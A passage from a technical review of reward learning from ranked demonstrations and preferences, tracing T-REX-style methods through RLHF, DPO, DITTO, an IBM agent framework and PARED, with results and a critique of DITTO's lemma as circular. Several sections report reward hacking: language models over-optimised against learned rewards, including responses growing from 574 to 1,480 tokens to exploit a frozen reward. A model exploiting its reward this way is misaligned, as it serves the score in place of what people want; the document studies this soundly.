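where π(s) is the policy's action, a is the recorded one and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, because value estimates for actions outside the dataset can be badly wrong.

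The table gives total scores over twelve simulated-robot datasets and one 3D game. ORIL and DWBC, both offline imitation methods, received some expert demonstrations.

| Method | Total score |
|---|---|
| TROFI | 1,051.9 |
| TD3+BC with the true reward | 1,026.4 |
| ORIL | 836.8 |
| DWBC | 682.0 |
| Behavioural cloning | 616.4 |
| TD3+BC with a constant reward | 468.1 |

The table shows TROFI ahead of the true reward because it uses TROFI's best result for each dataset, chosen from runs that ranked 5%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the trajectories. If the percentage is the same for all twelve robot datasets, TROFI's total is between 960 and 987, slightly below the true reward's 992 but well above ORIL's 806. Ranking 5% can mean ranking as few as ten trajectories. The researchers ranked trajectories by their true returns, so the main results do not show how well TROFI works with human judges.

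A constant reward did much worse here than in Shin and colleagues' tests, partly because TD3+BC does not reduce to plain behavior cloning when the rewards carry no information. How well a dataset tests reward learning therefore also depends on the offline algorithm. The 3D game is a poor test in either case, because TROFI scored 34.5, cloning 33.8 and a constant reward 33.1. These scores give little support to the paper's claim that rankings can replace a carefully engineered reward.

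Sestini and colleagues also examined why the learned reward sometimes beat the true one. On medium HalfCheetah data, TD3+BC's value estimates correlated with the actual discounted returns at 0.56 under the learned reward but only 0.14 under the true reward. Rescaling the true reward to resemble the learned one improved performance. Part of TROFI's advantage on that dataset therefore seems to come from a reward that is easier for the algorithm to use, rather than one that describes the goal better.

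### Combining preferences with ranked demonstrations

T-REX compares demonstrations only with each other. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, objected that this discards information, because a good demonstration is usually also better than the agent's current behavior. (The first author is Jason Brown of the University of Cambridge, not Daniel Brown.) Their method, LEOPARD, combines preferences, good demonstrations and deliberately bad ones in a single loss function.

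LEOPARD treats each trajectory in a ranking as a choice over everything ranked below it. Leaving out a constant for the judge's reliability, the probability of choosing trajectory i is

P(i) = exp R(i) / [exp R(i) + Σ exp R(k)]

where the sum covers every trajectory k ranked below i. With only two trajectories, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose demonstration C ranks above demonstration B, and the agent's own attempt is A. The loss then includes the probability of choosing C from {A, B, C} and of choosing B from {A, B}. Bad demonstrations go below the agent's attempts. The agent trains on the learned reward, produces new attempts and receives new preference labels, and the cycle repeats, so LEOPARD as tested is not an offline method.

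The researchers compared LEOPARD with two other ways of combining demonstrations and preferences, using 16 runs per task. On HalfCheetah, with four demonstrations and 256 preferences, LEOPARD's average final score was 5,650 and the best baseline's was 1,540. On Ant, the scores were 2,630 and 150. LEOPARD also scored higher than the baselines on the other two tasks. But mixing types of feedback did not always help. Using good demonstrations alone gave a better score than the mixture on Ant (3,000) and a slightly worse one on HalfCheetah (5,020).

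All the feedback came from simulated judges and trained agents. Jason Brown and colleagues did not run T-REX, so their results do not measure how much the extra comparisons improve on it. They cite T-REX and the 2019 workshop paper on Bayesian reward learning as background, and trace the preference part of their loss to Christiano and colleagues.

### Updating the reward during training

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, raised two objections to the REX methods. The first is that D-REX assumes adding noise steadily worsens behaviour, which may not hold in complex tasks. The second is that both T-REX and D-REX fix the reward before training the policy, so the reward can fail when the agent reaches states the demonstrations never covered.

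They gave no counterexample to support the first objection, and earlier measurements on Atari games and simulated robots had found a fairly steady decline. The second objection has much better support, from Christiano and colleagues' early experiments and from the spinning Reacher arm. They also described T-REX as needing large amounts of supervision, which is hard to reconcile with its use of twelve ranked demonstrations per game.

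LEOS-IL takes unranked data from several demonstrators of unknown skill. It assumes that the demonstrators mix actions from an optimal policy and a worse one in different proportions. It trains a classifier to predict who produced each recorded action, and uses the predictions to estimate both the demonstrators' skill and the probability that each action is optimal. An expert checks about five labels in case the method has confused good with bad.

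The agent then trains with a reward based on these probabilities. Meanwhile, the scoring model keeps training on the demonstrations and on the agent's new behaviour, which it treats as suboptimal. It also repeatedly reselects the demonstrated actions that look best, until the selection stops changing. This last step matters because a good agent eventually behaves much like the optimal demonstrator, and labelling its actions suboptimal corrupts the scores.

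In the harder test, only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's actions came from the optimal policy. LEOS-IL scored 5,932 on Ant, compared with 1,473 for the best baseline without access to the correct labels. That result fell to 3,316 without reselection and to 1,018 without the stopping rule, so updating the scores can hurt performance as well as improve it.

Pan and colleagues did not use T-REX or D-REX as baselines, and even their version without reselection kept updating its scoring model. Their experiments therefore do not test whether a fixed reward was the problem. The influence documented here is a background citation that criticizes the earlier work.

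### Summed reward or regret

OPRL, TROFI and LEOPARD all assume, as T-REX does, that people tend to prefer the segment with the higher summed reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2023), challenged that assumption. One of the authors is Scott Niekum, who also co-wrote the three REX papers. They proposed that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best ones available. When actions have predictable results,

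regret = V(start) − [summed reward + V(end)]

where V is the best return achievable from a state.

Suppose an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away, so V(start) is −5. From the start, one segment moves two steps towards the goal and another moves two steps away. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. But the first segment ends three steps from the goal and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, while the second ends seven steps away and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Applying the logistic function to the difference of 4 gives a 98% chance that a person prefers the first.

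The models can also favour opposite segments. In another of the paper's examples, one segment shows a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit, while the other shows a car avoiding a crash with only a scrape. The second segment has the lower summed reward because of the scrape, but it shows better decisions.

Knox and colleagues tested the idea on people by teaching Amazon Mechanical Turk workers the rules and payoffs of a delivery game, then asking them to compare short segments. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these best, with an average test loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people actually made, so the improvement is small.

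With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the other model, but with about 180 or more, both did.

Regret also removes the ambiguity about adding a constant to every reward, which T-REX handled on Atari by forcing rewards to be positive. In the goal example, changing the step reward from −1 to +1 would make the agent avoid the goal forever, but the regret model can distinguish the two rewards. Knox and colleagues proved that the regret model, given unlimited comparisons generated by regret, always recovers a reward function with the right optimal policies, whereas the summed-reward model sometimes cannot.

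The regret model requires extra computation because regret depends on the best achievable return under each candidate reward. Knox and colleagues approximated that return from a set of policies prepared in advance, using rewards linear in known features, and tested the approximation only in grid worlds. The model also assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less likely in tasks they do not understand well.

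The objection affects T-REX less than methods that ask people about short clips. Regret and summed reward rank two complete attempts identically if both start in the same state and chance plays no part. T-REX's judges ranked complete games, but T-REX applies that ranking to short segments that nobody judged. A segment from a better player probably shows better decisions more reliably than it shows higher scoring, so regret might fit these labels better than summed reward does. Knox and colleagues did not test this.

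They also suggested designing instructions or interfaces that lead people to judge segments as the learning algorithm assumes. They suspected that people can judge either the quality of a decision or its outcome, depending on their training and the question asked. The paper cites Bayesian REX but not T-REX, and it names Christiano and colleagues and later language-model work as examples of the summed-reward assumption it criticizes. Niekum worked on both this paper and the REX papers, but otherwise the documented link between them is a background citation.

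## Uptake in language-model training, 2019–2026

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next piece of text, and a reward function can score the finished response. In September 2019, a few months after T-REX and D-REX appeared, researchers at OpenAI published language models trained on rewards learned from human comparisons. Their loss function closely resembles T-REX's, but the citation record does not support the idea that Brown's work helped bring RLHF to language models.

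### The line of descent

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues showed people four candidate responses and asked them to pick the best. They trained the reward model r to maximise exp r(chosen) / Σ exp r(candidate), which for two candidates is the Bradley–Terry model. They wrote that they were following Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper, which shares three authors with theirs. They could therefore have taken the loss from that paper, so the fact that T-REX uses the same loss is not evidence that it influenced them.

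The language model then trained on a modified reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the model in training and ρ the original model. The second term limits how far π can move from ρ by penalising responses that π has made much more likely than they were under ρ. This keeps the text coherent and keeps the model in the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful. T-REX has no such penalty. It trains the agent towards behaviour far better than any demonstration and relies on the learned reward being accurate for that behaviour.

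Ziegler and colleagues also tested whether a fixed set of comparisons is enough. When the goal was a positive or descriptive style, a reward model trained only on the original model's samples did as well as one that the researchers kept retraining. But for summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the model with continued feedback 71% of the time. Learning the reward once, as T-REX does, can therefore work for language models, at least for simple goals.

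*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) later applied the approach to summaries on a larger scale. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to make GPT-3 follow instructions. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

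None of the four papers cites T-REX, D-REX or Bayesian REX, although Bayesian REX appeared too late for the first to cite it. The only first author named Brown in their reference lists is Tom Brown, for the GPT-3 paper. All four cite Christiano and colleagues, and Christiano co-wrote the first three.

Some papers do not cite Brown's work where a citation would have fitted. Stiennon and colleagues found that training lightly against their reward model improved summaries, but that training harder made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. They noted similar behaviour in learned rewards in robotics, citing a 2019 paper by Cabi and colleagues. Rafailov and colleagues cited earlier research on learning robots' rewards from preferences, but not Brown's.

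The papers document a complete line of development from Christiano's work to RLHF for language models that does not include Brown's work. Brown's work may still have had an effect, because researchers can absorb an idea without citing it.

In their survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) list T-REX, RLHF and DPO as examples of preference-based reinforcement learning. They call Christiano and colleagues' paper the seminal work on RLHF. They cite T-REX for the claim that preferences are a more practical and scalable source of rewards than demonstrations, and can lead to better-than-demonstrator performance. T-REX's experiments support the part about performance, but are weaker support for the part about practicality, because T-REX needs demonstrations as well as a ranking of them.

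### DITTO

Brown's work reached language-model training in 2024, through a method for imitating one person's writing. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam et al., 2024) introduced DITTO, a method for adapting a model to a user from fewer than ten writing samples. Ordinary RLHF takes thousands of comparisons, more than any one user will supply. DITTO creates comparisons automatically by assuming that the user's text is better than anything the model writes.

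DITTO starts with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on the samples, which is behavioural cloning for text. The model then writes ten responses to each sample's prompt, trains on comparisons between texts, writes new responses and trains again. After t rounds, the ranking is

demonstrations ≥ samples from round t ≥ … ≥ samples from round 0

In each training batch, 70% of the comparisons rank a demonstration above a current sample, 20% rank a demonstration above an older sample, and 10% rank a newer sample above an older one.

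Shaikh and colleagues credit T-REX as the first to show that ranked demonstrations can train a policy to outperform the demonstrator, and D-REX with removing the need for human rankings. They also cite D-REX as a precedent for ranking texts by which policy produced them, without anyone judging the texts. D-REX ranks runs of a cloned policy by how much noise was added, so the learned reward can keep rising beyond the demonstrator's level. But their own method, DITTO, always ranks the demonstrations highest, so a response that improves on the user's text is still ranked below it.

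The training step uses DPO. Suppose a policy should earn a high reward r without straying far from a reference model π_ref, with α setting the strength of the penalty for straying. The best policy is then

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r = α log(π\*/π_ref) + α log Z. In a comparison between two responses to the same prompt, the Z terms cancel. DPO can therefore put the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry loss:

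loss = −log σ(α log [π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − α log [π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)])

Here y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the other response, and σ is the logistic function. DITTO used α = 0.05. If training has raised the log-probability of a demonstration by 10 and lowered that of a sample by 10, the scaled difference is 0.05 × 20 = 1, and the implied probability of preferring the demonstration is 0.731.

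The main test used seven training samples from each of 20 authors, ten of whom wrote emails and blog posts and ten of whom wrote news articles. GPT-4 compared two generated texts with a held-out text by the same author and chose the more similar one. In a separate study, 16 people wrote four example emails each and then chose between the methods' outputs on new email tasks. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

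| Method | Emails and blogs | News articles | 16-person study |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7 | 82.5 | 68.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.8 | 73.9 | 55.5 |
| SPIN, another self-training method | 51.6 | 62.1 | – |
| GPT-4 with the samples in its prompt | 63.9 | 53.7 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 with the user's own instructions | – | – | 46.9 |
| GPT-4 with the task alone | 31.9 | 19.4 | 27.3 |
| Mistral 7B with the samples in its prompt | 46.9 | 40.4 | – |
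| Mistral 7B with the task alone | 27.3 | 18.1 | – |

DITTO averaged 77.09% over the two author tests. It beat GPT-4 given the same samples, which is a good result for a method that started from Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, but the difference on emails and blogs was not statistically significant.

These figures do not show whether DITTO outperforms its demonstrators, because the methods were compared only with one another and not with human-written text. Each column therefore averages 50%. Even with human-written text included, the author tests could not show DITTO outperforming an author, because they measure resemblance to that author, and no method can surpass the author on that measure.

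The researchers also tested DITTO with parts removed. On emails and blogs, the full method had a win rate of 70.1%. Drawing all the samples at the start reduced this to 57.3%, and dropping the comparisons with older samples reduced it to 63.6%. Dropping the comparisons between rounds, the part most like D-REX's ranking of better and worse policies, reduced it only to 68.1%. Most of the benefit therefore came from comparing demonstrations with fresh samples.

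One of the paper's authors also tried supplying preferences instead of demonstrations. Four demonstrations with DITTO worked better than 500 comparisons between the original model's outputs, probably because none of those outputs was close to what the author wanted. This result is preliminary because it comes from only one person, but it complicates the survey's view that preferences are the more practical kind of feedback.

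### What DITTO's lemma proves

Shaikh and colleagues write that they can prove DITTO extrapolates beyond the demonstrator, and base this on a lemma adapted from the D-REX theorem. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(π‖π′), the average of log(π/π′) over responses drawn from π, which is zero only when the two policies are identical. The objective for a policy π is its expected reward minus the penalty:

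J(π) = E_π[r] − αD(π‖π_ref)

Substituting the expression for r from the DPO derivation makes the π_ref terms cancel, which leaves

J(π) = E[α log Z] − αD(π‖π\*)

For the best policy π\*, the divergence is zero, so J(π\*) = E[α log Z]. It follows that

J(π) = J(π\*) − αD(π‖π\*)

The lemma says that the learned policy π̂ is guaranteed a higher expected reward than the demonstrations if

J(π\*) − E_demo[r] > αD(π̂‖π\*) − αD(π̂‖π_ref)

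Moving the first term on the right over to the left produces J(π\*) − αD(π̂‖π\*), which is J(π̂), or E_π̂[r] − αD(π̂‖π_ref). The same penalty now appears on both sides. Cancelling it leaves

E_π̂[r] > E_demo[r]

The lemma is circular because its condition and its conclusion are the same statement, that DITTO beats the demonstrator.

A small example confirms this. One prompt has two possible responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, the reference model picks each half the time, and α = 1. The best policy picks the good response with probability 0.731, and J(π\*) is 0.620. If the learned policy picks it with probability 0.6, its divergence is 0.040 from the best policy and 0.020 from the reference model. The condition then requires the demonstrations' average reward to be below 0.620 − 0.040 + 0.020 = 0.6, which is the learned policy's expected reward.

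The D-REX theorem is more informative than DITTO's version because it assumes a limit on the error in the learned reward, and this assumption is different from the theorem's conclusion. DITTO's version has no term for that error.

DITTO defines the expert as the policy with the highest possible expected reward, so no policy can outperform the expert. At most, the learned policy could beat a few demonstrations that happened to be worse than the expert's average. Real writers are not optimal, so DITTO might still improve on them, but neither the lemma nor the experiments show that it does.

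### T-REX for language-model agents

In March 2026, researchers at IBM reused T-REX more directly, to guide agents that diagnose failures in IT systems. Yang, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents based on Digital-Twin MDP*, started from the problem that companies have few recorded diagnoses, many of them poor, and cannot let an agent practise on live systems. T-REX suits this because it learns from bad attempts as well as good ones. The framework works as follows:

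1. A language model reads the agent's logs and reduces each turn to a state and an action. The state records which parts of the system look like the cause of the failure, which look affected by it and which look normal. The action is the part that the agent examines next.
2. Another language model scores each diagnosis against the known cause, and the scores give a ranking.
3. T-REX learns a reward for each combination of state and action from the ranking.
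4. Conservative Q-learning, an offline algorithm that gives low values to actions its data does not support, trains a small policy on that reward.
5. While the agent works, the small policy suggests parts to examine, removes unpromising ones or changes their order. The language model's own weights stay the same.

The training data consisted of 819 attempts at 12 incidents by agents running on several language models. The researchers then ran the guided agent 15 times on each of six new incidents, describing the system's parts by name, by name and type, or by position in the network of connections. Guidance improved diagnosis significantly under every strategy with the last two descriptions, but the improvement was not significant with names alone. With the network description, removing unpromising parts also cut the agent's input from 439,000 tokens to 305,000 and the time from 841 seconds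 to 778.

Guidance also helped a second type of agent and carried over to software-code failures in the same application. Medium-sized language models gained the most. However, the tests covered only six incidents, and repeated runs of the same incident are a poor substitute for more incidents.

Policies using T-REX's reward ranked above those trained by behavioural cloning or on a single reward at the end of each attempt. Yang and colleagues conclude that step-by-step rewards give a better learning signal. But the end-of-attempt reward recorded only whether the agent had found the root cause, while the ranking given to T-REX in the main tests also reflected how well the agent had traced the failure through the system. T-REX's advantage may come partly from this extra information.

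This clearly reuses T-REX with its original loss, but the reward network scores short lists of numbers, much like those in the simulated-robot tasks, rather than text. The results also don't test extrapolation, since the comparison is with the same agent without guidance, not with the best recorded attempts.

### Learning rewards from demonstrations of text

Sun and van der Schaar point out that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning of language models are both forms of behavioural cloning, which means learning by imitating demonstrations. In behavioural cloning, one mistake leads to unfamiliar states and so to more mistakes. In the worst case, the expected number of errors grows with the square of the length of the attempt. If the learner can practise and receive corrections on its own attempts, the number grows only in proportion to the length. Practice is easy with text, because choosing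 a word simply adds it to the text so far. The learner also needs a reward, and inverse reinforcement learning offers a way to get one from the demonstrations.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, July 2026) takes this approach with a method called PARED. The method describes each response by eight features: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, a breakdown by topic, and length. A simple classifier learns to use these features to tell demonstrations from the model's own responses, and the reward is its estimate of how likely a response is to be a demonstration. As the model improves, the researchers keep retraining the classifier on the model's latest responses.

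They tested PARED on a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with 4,000 demonstrations, written for either adults or children. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's responses beat the original model's in 79.0% of the comparisons that had a winner. Adding PARED raised this to 85.8%, while adding DPO instead raised it to 82.0%. The DPO training treated the demonstrations as preferred to saved responses from the model, which is DITTO's basic comparison without the fresh samples.

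PARED also isolates the effect of learning the reward only once, as T-REX does. With the classifier frozen, the fine-tuned model's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens because longer responses scored higher. By the end, the frozen reward ranked the model's responses above the demonstrations about 92% of the time, yet their win rate against the original model was only 58.1%. With the classifier retrained, length stayed near 648 tokens. With length removed from the features, the frozen and retrained versions scored almost the same, 83.7% and 84.6%. A fixed reward can therefore work well once someone has found and removed any feature that is easy to exploit.

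The results were less consistent elsewhere. On a Gemma model, PARED after fine-tuning won 61.8% of comparisons, while simply maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores won 75.9%. Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations in the main experiments. A single language model judged the responses, comparing the trained models with their own starting points, not with GPT-5.1, so this work does not test whether a model can outperform its demonstrator either.

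PARED cites neither DITTO nor any of Brown's papers. Wiliński and colleagues place PARED in the tradition of adversarial imitation, which also includes AIRL. Methods in that tradition do not need the rankings of demonstrations that T-REX and D-REX were built to use.

### Uncertainty in reward models

Bayesian REX could be useful in RLHF, where a language model can exploit errors in a single reward model. DITTO, the IBM framework and PARED do not cite it. Sun and van der Schaar describe two 2025 papers, by Shen and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues, on choosing which responses people should compare. Both use the same kind of linear reward as Bayesian REX, with features taken from a language model.

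Bayesian REX measures uncertainty by sampling many sets of weights, whereas the 2025 methods find the single best-fitting set and estimate its uncertainty from the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the comparisons determine the weights. In this model, a comparison whose predicted winner has probability p adds information in proportion to p(1 − p), and adds more when the two responses have very different features. The 2025 methods choose the comparisons that together give the most information.

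They are meant to save people's time, not to detect a policy that exploits its reward. Sun and van der Schaar trace them to Fisher information theory and the statistics of experimental design, so their resemblance to Bayesian REX is not evidence that they derive from it.
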